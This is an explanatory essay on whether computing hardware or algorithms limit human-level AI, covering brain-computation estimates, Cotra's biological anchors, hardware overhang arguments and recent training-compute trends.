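# Hardware and algorithms as limits on human-level AI, and the cognitive functions least understood

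## What it means for hardware or algorithms to be the limit

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, not only one specialty such as chess or translation. Building it takes computing power and methods that turn that power into ability. Researchers have disagreed since the middle of the twentieth century over which is in short supply. Some think computers have been powerful enough for a long time, but nobody knows how to program them. Others think the methods come fairly readily once researchers have machines fast enough to try them out. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, because writers use "human-level", "limit" and "understood" to mean different things.

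### Two standards for human-level AI

One standard counts tasks: a machine is at human level when it can do every cognitive task, or nearly every one, as well as people can. The best-known version comes from surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) tried to capture the idea with the term "high-level machine intelligence", and a later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), defined this as the point at which unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself the point, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. This definition includes manual work, which the cognitive version leaves out. It is also stricter than the one in an older survey, which asked only for a machine that could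 carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Because the machine must be cheaper than a worker, the definition already depends on hardware, and a system that matched people in everything but cost a thousand times their wages would not meet it.

The other standard is based on the abilities that tasks require. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth of its mental abilities and in its proficiency at each. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Ten abilities count for 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them,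 vision, hearing and speed. The list excludes motor skill and touch. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% on this scale, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories, a gap that the total alone would hide. Newer models have since replaced both, so these totals are out of date.

A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in the tenth would average 90%, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would be zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence in people means adequacy in every domain, since an extreme deficit in one usually impairs the whole person. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, also interprets the well-educated-adult standard as requiring a system to match such an adult in every ability. It warns that although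 the theory of human abilities is older than the argument about AI, the adaptation of the tests, the weights and the pass mark are recent choices, and whoever makes them should disclose them.

A person or machine can do well by one standard and fail the other. No human meets the survey definition, because nobody outperforms every specialist at every task, but a well-educated adult meets the profile standard by definition. A machine might take over a great deal of paid work without being able to retain what it learned last week, if its employers kept good notes for it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and describe their measure as one of human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". The task standard is more natural for forecasting, while the profile is more useful for finding out what is missing because it names each gap.

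### Compute, software and effective compute

Researchers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model, and inference compute is the FLOP used to run the finished model. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* cites the report's estimate that the largest training runs likely exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. A single chip running continuously at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take about 3,000 years to do that many operations, and 12,000 such chips would take just under 100 days. Either kind of compute can run short without the other. For example, a company may manage to train a model but then find it too expensive to run.

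An algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer follows. In present-day AI, the important algorithms govern how a model learns from data and how its parts connect. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, groups algorithms and data together as software. Algorithmic progress means reaching the same capability with less training compute. Epoch AI considers the term something of a misnomer because better data may account for much of the reduction, so "software progress" is the safer term when data are included.

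To put hardware and methods on one scale, imagine a graph of capability against training compute. A better method moves the whole curve to the left, so that a given capability costs less. If it costs a third of what it did, the method is three times as efficient. Effective compute is then

E = A × C

where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods relative to a stated baseline. A developer with ten times the compute and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute, which means that a rival still using the baseline methods would need thirty times the original compute to keep up. On a logarithmic scale the two contributions add instead of multiplying, and in this example compute supplies about two-thirds of the gain and methods about one-third.

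The formula, which Epoch AI acknowledges is a simplification, assumes that a method saves the same factor at every scale. If the saving grows with compute, A depends on C, and their contributions can't be cleanly separated. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is another problem for the formula because it achieves an existing capability with much less compute but does not let the same compute produce capabilities beyond those of the larger model.

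Effective compute also assumes that the old methods would have reached the same result given enough compute. A is undefined for an ability that the baseline methods cannot produce at any scale. The measure therefore works well when inputs can substitute for each other, and badly when one of them is missing.

### Three senses of "limit"

An input can be the limit because the goal can't be reached without a minimum amount of it. It can also be the limit because one more unit of it would help more than one more unit of any other input. Or people may call it the limit because it grows more slowly than the other inputs and so slows progress.

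A hypothetical laboratory shows how these can give different answers. It has 100 units of effective compute, and human-level AI requires 10,000 units plus a way of storing lasting memories that nobody has yet devised. Algorithms are the limit in terms of minimums, because even a million times as many chips would not supply the missing method. With another billion dollars, the laboratory could buy 50% more compute, which would take it to 150 units, or fund research that makes its existing methods 10% more efficient, which would take it to 110. The next dollar should therefore go to hardware. In terms of pace, algorithms are the slower input if the laboratory's compute triples every year while the efficiency of its methods doubles. If those two rates were swapped, hardware would be the slower input, but the answers about the minimum and the next dollar would stay the same.

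At these rates, effective compute grows sixfold a year, and the laboratory passes 10,000 units in under three years. If the memory method is still missing, the laboratory will then have enough computing power for human-level AI but still be unable to build it. Researchers call this a hardware overhang, meaning that more computing power exists than human-level AI would need and only the algorithms are missing. Two people could accept every figure in the example and still disagree about whether hardware or algorithms are holding the laboratory back.

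Human-level AI could arrive before both hardware and software reach human level. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) defines human-level hardware as hardware that performs as many computations per second as a brain, at no greater cost than running a brain. Human-level software uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does. The two together would give human-level AI, but a surplus of one might make up for a shortfall of the other.

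AI Impacts, a forecasting project, derived a test from these definitions. If hardware mattered much more than software, human-level AI should appear at about the same time as human-level hardware. In an estimate last revised in 2020, the project put the chance that such hardware already existed at 30%, and it took this as some evidence against hardware mattering that much. This evidence is weak because the project's simplest calculation placed the arrival of human-level hardware anywhere from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future, a range too wide for the test to rule out much.

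### Two senses of "understood"

When someone calls a mental function "understood", they may mean that somebody can build a system that performs it or that somebody can explain how the brain performs it. It is possible to build the system without having the explanation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) expected this of machines that learn. He thought the teacher of such a machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. This describes today's large language models well, because their developers wrote the learning procedure but not the procedure by which the trained model answers a question. It is harder to find a function that somebody can fully explain but nobody can build, since a complete explanation of how the brain performs it would itself be a recipe for a program, given a fast enough computer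 to run it.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that if a computer needs a great deal of computation to do a task as well as a person, its designers do not understand the mechanisms for doing it efficiently. He accepted that researchers were free to use methods not observed in people, or far more computation than people can manage. Chess programs, he wrote, played at grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". Go programs were still weak at the time, and McCarthy suspected this was because they could not divide the board into regions, analyse each one and then work out how the regions interact, as people do.

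Programs have since beaten the best human Go players, and nobody first had to write down how people divide the board. Go is thus understood well enough for engineers to build a player, but nobody can fully state what happens in a human player's head. McCarthy's criterion of efficiency also applies to hardware, because by his reasoning designers need some of their computing power to make up for knowledge they lack.

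### The origin of the dispute

Turing wrote in 1950 that "the problem is mainly one of programming". Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing favoured the low end, and he would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ for the imitation game, his test of whether a machine can pass for a person in typed conversation. A store of 10⁷ was already practicable, and he expected engineers to achieve the roughly hundredfold increase. He thought faster machines were probably unnecessary, since the parts comparable to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells. Writing the program would be slow, because at his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years to produce about 10⁹ digits. As a quicker method, he proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind, which people could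 then educate.

Hans Moravec, a student of McCarthy's, argued the opposite. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he estimated that existing computers were a million times less powerful than an intelligent nervous system, and he blamed this gap for the field's disappointing progress. He compared AI with the history of flight. Flying with a weak engine is "heartbreakingly difficult", but with enough power anything will fly, and designers refine the aerodynamics most effectively after some experience with bad aeroplanes. He also claimed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them.

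McCarthy called that last claim "simply false" in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and he thought the computers of 1976 could reach it if someone programmed them well enough. He also argued that if a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it slowly, since on Moravec's own estimates an existing machine could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. This is a strong reply to the claim that the solutions were known. It is a weaker reply to Moravec's other argument, that faster machines would let researchers compare and improve rival schemes by experiment, because a scheme that takes two days per picture is very hard to improve by trial and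 error.

McCarthy partly conceded this himself. In the same comments, he wrote that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power". His position is consistent if two senses of "limit" are kept separate. New ideas were the only thing AI strictly lacked, but more speed might still be the quickest way to get them. In 2007 he still maintained that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, remembered this view as the orthodoxy of the 1970s, along with McCarthy's joke that the missing breakthroughs amounted to two Newtons and three Einsteins.

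Moravec (1998) claimed in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that the performance of AI machines tends to improve at the rate at which researchers get access to faster hardware. In a discussion of the article hosted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked what drove this progress. If it was the speed of the typical researcher's computer, he argued, the field could advance faster by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. His question exposes a gap in the argument, because even if AI kept pace with hardware for decades, an extra researcher might still contribute more than an extra machine. Moravec's case also depended on his estimate of how much computing a brain does, because without one nobody can tell whether the hardware falls short.

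## How much computation the work of a human brain may take

Researchers estimate how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to do what a brain does, because the brain doesn't work in these operations and its FLOP/s can't be measured directly. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Much of the spread comes from disagreement about what the computer has to reproduce. If it only has to perform the same tasks, it can use any method that works, but if it has to copy the brain's physical processes, it must compute those too.

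### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. About a million fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges or movement in one small patch of the image about ten times per second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 10⁹, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up by size gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

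Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer doing 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, which would explain why the two were nearly even. But nobody had measured that efficiency, so a brain estimate ten times higher would also have passed the check if the efficiency were assumed to be one three-hundredth.

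The method assumes that the retina only detects edges and motion, and that the rest of the brain does as much computation per unit of volume as the retina. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, questioned both assumptions after consulting more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The retina also anticipates motion, adapts to different lighting and signals when something it had predicted is absent. Neural networks that predict the firing of its output cells use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The multiplier from retina to brain is just as uncertain, ranging from a thousand to a million depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain, and scaling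 up the figure from the network models gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith applied the same approach to the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten pictures per second that people can recognise. In his middle case, he assumes that fully matching human recognition would take 100 times more computation, and that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity. The visual cortex has 1–10% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls the factor of 100 and the 1% "very made-up".

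### Counting synapses and spikes

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which travel along a fibre to junctions called synapses. Carlsmith gave most weight to an estimate that counts the spikes arriving at synapses. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. A simple model of one spike's effect on the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the process is more complicated. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Working out whether each neuron then fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which is also 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

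This method assumes that a process inside a cell affects behaviour only if it changes the signals the cell sends. It also assumes that the same estimate covers learning, and that the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse through the tissue, add little to the total. Carlsmith makes the last assumption because these signals are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes, or have a less clear role in performing tasks. He is less sure about learning. Some evidence also suggests a figure well above his range. Researchers have built a neural network that imitates a single neuron in detail, and using a similar network for every neuron might take about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

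Overall, he judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at any cognitive task, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These figures are estimates of what would be enough, and a design more efficient than the brain's could need less.

In the full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith cautions that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. Neuroscience provides few ways to check these estimates. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet as of 2020 nobody had simulated a worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations. Carlsmith also cites an experiment in which Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard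 methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor. Although they could observe and alter everything in it, the methods did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information. Better recordings of the brain may therefore not be enough to show which of its details matter.

### Simulating the brain in detail

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, addresses the more demanding question of how much computing it would take to run a working copy of a human brain. The estimate depends on the level of detail. A model that lumps neurons into populations needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a model of every neuron's spikes needs 10¹⁸. Tracking the electrical state of each small compartment of each neuron raises the figure to 10²², and adding the cells' chemistry raises it to 10²⁵. Simulating individual molecules would take 10⁴³.

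The spiking model is the closest to Carlsmith's method, but it needs a thousand times as much computation as his central estimate. Sandberg and Bostrom update every connection 1,000 times per second whether or not a spike arrives, whereas Carlsmith counts work only when one does, at most about once a second. (The inputs in Sandberg and Bostrom's table multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the total they give.) Constant updating makes sense for someone who wants a faithful copy of a brain and does not know what can safely be left out, but it gives little indication of the minimum computation a machine would need to do a person's job.

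Based on 2008 hardware trends, they expected a million dollars to buy enough computing power for the compartment model in 2033 if computing power grew at the rate of supercomputers, and in 2068 if it grew at the rate of ordinary computers. Computing power is only one obstacle to emulation. A successor to the roadmap by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) also lists recording the brain's activity and mapping its structure as core requirements.

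### Energy and communication

Physics might set an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, a computer must spend at least kT ln 2 of energy to erase one bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Ordinary floating-point operations erase bits, and if each erased only one, an ideal computer using the same power could perform about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. At eight bits per operation, the limit would be about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

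This limits the brain only if the brain's operations erase bits at a similar rate. In theory, a machine can perform complicated computations while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith still thought it unlikely that matching the brain takes more computation than the limit, partly because several of the experts were confident that it doesn't and partly because his other methods gave lower estimates.

Another approach estimates how fast the brain moves information. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a supercomputer benchmark, traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how quickly a machine can follow the links in a large random network. If a spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link, then 1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, give 0.18–6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The best supercomputer of 2014 reached 0.23 × 10¹⁴, which is within that range. AI Impacts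 found that supercomputers perform around 500 FLOP per link. If the brain has the same ratio, it does the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

AI Impacts presents this estimate as a relatively independent check on others. It doesn't require guessing what a neuron computes, but like Carlsmith's, it multiplies synapses by firing rates. The main difference is the conversion factor, which is about 500 FLOP per spike instead of 1 to 100. That factor comes from how engineers balance supercomputers, and there is no strong reason to expect the brain to have the same balance.

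### From running a brain to training one

All these figures are for running a mind that has already developed. Producing one takes far more computation. An image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. The nearest human equivalent of training is growing up. A person of about 32 has lived for 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s their brain has performed about 10²⁴ FLOP.

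Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Nvidia's B200, a chip that AI companies now use in large numbers, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The comparison changes a good deal across Carlsmith's range, and more again at the 10²¹ that he thought unlikely:

| Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP in 10⁹ seconds | GPT-4's training, in lifetimes | Grok 4's training, in lifetimes | B200 chips to match the brain's speed |
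|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 | 1/200 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 | 1/2 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 1/5 | 5 | 50 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 1/50,000 | 1/2,000 | 500,000 |

On the central estimate, GPT-4 was trained with twenty lifetimes' worth of computation and still fell well short of a well-educated adult. One explanation is that its methods learn much less per operation than a brain does. Another is that the lifetime sum leaves out the structure a newborn's brain already has, which evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. The brain estimate could also be too low. The sum doesn't establish which explanation is right, but anyone who accepts Carlsmith's range has to explain the gap by something other than the amount of computation in one human life.

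Memory also limits what a chip can do. Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 10¹⁴ bytes, one for each synapse, and a B200 holds about 2 × 10¹¹. One chip may therefore be fast enough for two brains but have only a five-hundredth of the memory needed for one. Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking model needs 80 times as much memory as Moravec estimated, which would take about 40,000 chips.

AI Impacts reasoned that a person who earns $100 an hour costs as much as $2.6 million of hardware that lasts three years. Using its own estimate of the brain's computing power, it concluded that computers would compete with people at between 0.4 × 10¹⁰ and 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. If a B200 costs $40,000, it delivers about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, not counting the cost of power and the surrounding machines. By this reckoning, hardware has probably entered the range in which it could do a brain's work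 at a human wage.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used such estimates to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to AXRP (2021), a podcast that interviewed her, the report aims to model this date probabilistically. The model estimates how much compute it would take to train such a system by analogy with several quantities in biology, which Cotra called anchors.

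The lifetime anchor is the sum above, which Epoch AI also describes as the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. Cotra's median for this anchor was about 10²⁸ FLOP rather than the bare 10²⁴, which allows for machines that learn much less efficiently than children. The evolution anchor, at the other extreme, is the total computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons, around 10⁴¹ FLOP, on the theory that developers might have to repeat the whole search that produced human intelligence.

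Three neural network anchors lie in between. They assume a network that uses about as much computation per second as a brain, and they work out how much training it needs from trends in existing networks, where larger models need more data. The three differ in their "effective horizon", which is how much experience the system needs before it can tell whether a small change to itself has helped. Training compute is then

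F × N × H

where F is the FLOP used per second of experience, N is the number of training samples and H is the horizon in seconds. With 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, 10¹⁵ samples and a horizon of one second, training takes 10³¹ FLOP, which is about Cotra's median for the short-horizon version. If the system could only judge a change after a day of work, the same network would need nearly 100,000 times more. The genome anchor also assumes that the system runs at about the brain's speed, but gives it only about as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes, and a horizon of years.

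To estimate when transformative AI would arrive, Cotra gave the neural network anchors a combined weight of 65%, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each and the lifetime anchor 5%. She reserved the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. She then assumed that better methods would lower the requirements over time, and projected how fast computing would get cheaper and how much a developer would be willing to spend. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that someone can afford the training by then, and it reached 50% around 2050.

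### The dispute over the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that a brain and an AI system produce intelligence in different ways, so the resources one uses do not determine what the other needs. The brain runs on 20 watts, for example, but nobody would have predicted human-level AI for the year in which engineers could supply 20 watts to a computer. In his view, nobody can know how much compute the right algorithm needs before having it, and carefully weighting several unfounded estimates only makes the result look better founded than it is.

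Scott Alexander noted in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that the error could go in either direction. Human designers might do better than the blind chance of evolution, or worse, since many biological processes are still far beyond human technology.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of the criticism targeted assumptions the report explicitly does not make. Cotra had not claimed that developers would build transformative AI in any of the ways the anchors describe, or that the compute model settled the date once everything else was considered. Karnofsky treated the anchors as limits, as the title of *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021) indicates. He also accepted that someone who expected AI sooner for unrelated reasons would find nothing in the report to change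 their mind. This defends the report well as a rough guide, but gives up most of its claim to a median date, which is what readers mostly remembered.

Carl Shulman, a longtime writer on AI forecasting, defended the emphasis on hardware more directly. He argued that the compute available to AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so compute, as the input that changes most, deserves most of the modelling. He also thought that the evolution anchor rules out extremely high requirements, because evolution produced human intelligence with that much computation. One objection is that the anchor counts only the computation done by nervous systems. Animals evolved in the real world, which didn't have to be simulated, and a simulation rich enough to replace it might take more computation than the brains.

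Chess gives some support to both sides. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, commissioned a comparison between Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship, and an engine from about twenty years later. With the newer software, a team could have won in 1995 using about 50 times less computation. Two decades of hardware improvements would have helped by a factor of well over 1,000. But software looks far more important if the target is the newer engine's standard of play, because no practical increase in computing power would bring Fritz up to it. Shulman's argument is stronger if present methods would eventually reach human-level AI, and Yudkowsky's is stronger if no practical increase in computing power would get them there.

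In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits her report with foreseeing the boom that came from training ever larger models, but says that a date around the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". He puts the dates now under discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra's assumption about how fast methods improve now looks too cautious. For the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, she assumed that compute requirements would halve about every three years and fall at most a hundredfold. Researchers have since measured much faster gains in language models. Grok 4's training compute is still a twentieth of her median for the lifetime anchor and a 20,000th of her median for the short-horizon anchor, so if transformative AI arrives soon, it will have needed much less raw compute than most of her anchors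 implied.

### Hardware overhang

In a hardware overhang, discovering the missing algorithm could have sudden effects. A Foresight Institute essay, which used Moravec's numbers and the personal computers of 2008, raised the possibility that the "secret sauce" of AI would arrive when the processing power to run a human mind was already cheap. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg developed the argument in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). They pointed out that hardware has more time to get cheaper if the software takes much longer, as people who doubt that hardware will bring human-level AI often say it will. When the software arrives, its owners can immediately run many copies at high speed, and those copies can work on improving AI. A later arrival would therefore mean a faster transition, with less time for society to adjust.

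Current methods produce part of this effect without any delay, because training a system takes much more compute than running it. A set of chips that performs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days sustains about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If the trained system needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, its developer could run about 60,000 copies on the same chips the day after training ended, or about 600 if each copy needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The argument for an overhang is weaker if the algorithm is developed in stages. Developers already run their best methods on the most powerful hardware they can afford, and each improvement gives them a somewhat more capable system, so a series of improvements would use up the surplus gradually. The first version of a new method also tends to waste computation, so early human-level systems could need a lot of it even if later ones needed little. The surplus is also hard to verify in advance because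 it depends on how much computation an unknown algorithm will need. Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty about the anchors.

### Byrnes's "brain in a box"

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work and how to make it safe, expects AI to overtake people suddenly. In *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"* (2025), he argues that large language models will not lead to human-level AI, but that a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the human brain's, eventually will. He thinks this algorithm is fairly simple and will need little compute to train or run. On this view, language models need enormous training runs because of their own limitations, not because intelligence requires them. A small group without a giant data centre could then go quickly from an unimpressive prototype to a system far more capable than people.

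*We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* (lsusr, 2021) had made a less developed version of the claim. It holds that AI has enough data and hardware but lacks a theory of how mammalian brains work, and that the core of human learning would fit into a handful of scientific papers. lsusr calls this a gut instinct. Donald Hobson replied in the comments that hardware or algorithms may be a false choice, since either much more hardware with existing algorithms or better algorithms with existing hardware could reach the goal.

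The lifetime sum shows why Byrnes's claim about compute is at least possible. A thousand B200 chips at full speed would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days, and many organisations can afford a thousand chips. But at the top of Carlsmith's range, the same chips would need more than a year and a half. The sum also covers only one successful run of an algorithm that already works. Researchers looking for that algorithm would also need compute for failed attempts and for reproducing whatever evolution built into the brain before birth. A system that has to learn by acting in the physical world could not fit thirty years of experience into six days, however fast its chips were.

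Other critics question how large the jump would be. Language models already do much skilled work, and they are likely to be more capable still by the time anyone finds a brain-like algorithm. A system using that algorithm would then have to outperform them as well as people, and large companies with far more hardware could copy it once it showed promise. Byrnes's answer depends on the new algorithm being so much better that existing systems hardly matter. Nobody can test that without the algorithm. The human brain is good evidence that an efficient algorithm exists, but we can't infer much from it about how hard one is to find.

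## How fast computing power grows and what could stop it

The compute used in the largest training runs for language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI puts the plausible range at fourfold to sixfold. Small differences in the rate change forecasts by years. Cotra's median for the short-horizon anchor is 20,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4 in 2025. A developer would reach it around 2031 if compute grew fivefold a year, or about 2036 if it grew 2.5-fold.

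### The factors of training compute

The compute in a training run is a product of four numbers:

C = n × p × t × u

where n is the number of chips, p is the peak FLOP/s of each chip, t is the length of the run in seconds and u is utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice.

GPT-4 makes a convenient example. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If the chips achieved a third of that, the run took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI has also measured how fast each factor grew in the most compute-intensive models from 2018 on. Applying those rates to the same run gives:

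| Factor | A run like GPT-4's | Growth per year | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25,000 | 1.69× | 42,000 |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.41× | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Length of run | 95 days | 1.53× | 145 days |
| Utilisation | 33% | 1.1× | 37% |
| Training compute | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.0× | 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Training compute for these models, measured directly, grew slightly faster, at 4.17× a year. The product of the separate rates is lower because different models lack figures for different factors, so each rate comes from a slightly different set of models. The utilisation rate is the least reliable because it is based on only 22 models.

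Epoch AI estimates that training runs have grown 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. If total compute grew fivefold a year and chips kept getting 1.41 times faster each year, the number of chips per run must have grown about 2.5-fold a year, or less if utilisation improved.

Growth in training compute can also be divided into higher spending and cheaper computation. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the observed fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth and cheaper computation for one-quarter. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

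### Clusters and spending in 2026

Analysts measure a data centre's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Epoch AI finds that the largest site had 80,000 of them in August 2024 and that the record has doubled every seven months since. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, now has about 1.5 million. Meta plans 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by January 2028. The highest power draw at any site has doubled more slowly, every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The largest sites now draw close to a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes.

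The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus forecast for 2026 capital spending on AI rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Epoch AI estimates that AI infrastructure accounted for 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter.

Much less is public about what companies do with these machines. Grok 4, from 2025, is still the largest training run with a known estimate. At one-third utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than eight times as much as Grok 4 took, but this only shows that a larger run is possible. Josh You acknowledges in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on closed frontier models after early 2025 are limited. The fivefold trend is therefore well supported up to about then and partly extrapolated afterwards. Indirect evidence suggests that the trend hasn't collapsed. OpenAI's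 total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing at the same rate. But a company's total also covers experiments and service to customers, so it can grow even if training runs don't get larger.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, each whole-number generation of GPT used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year.

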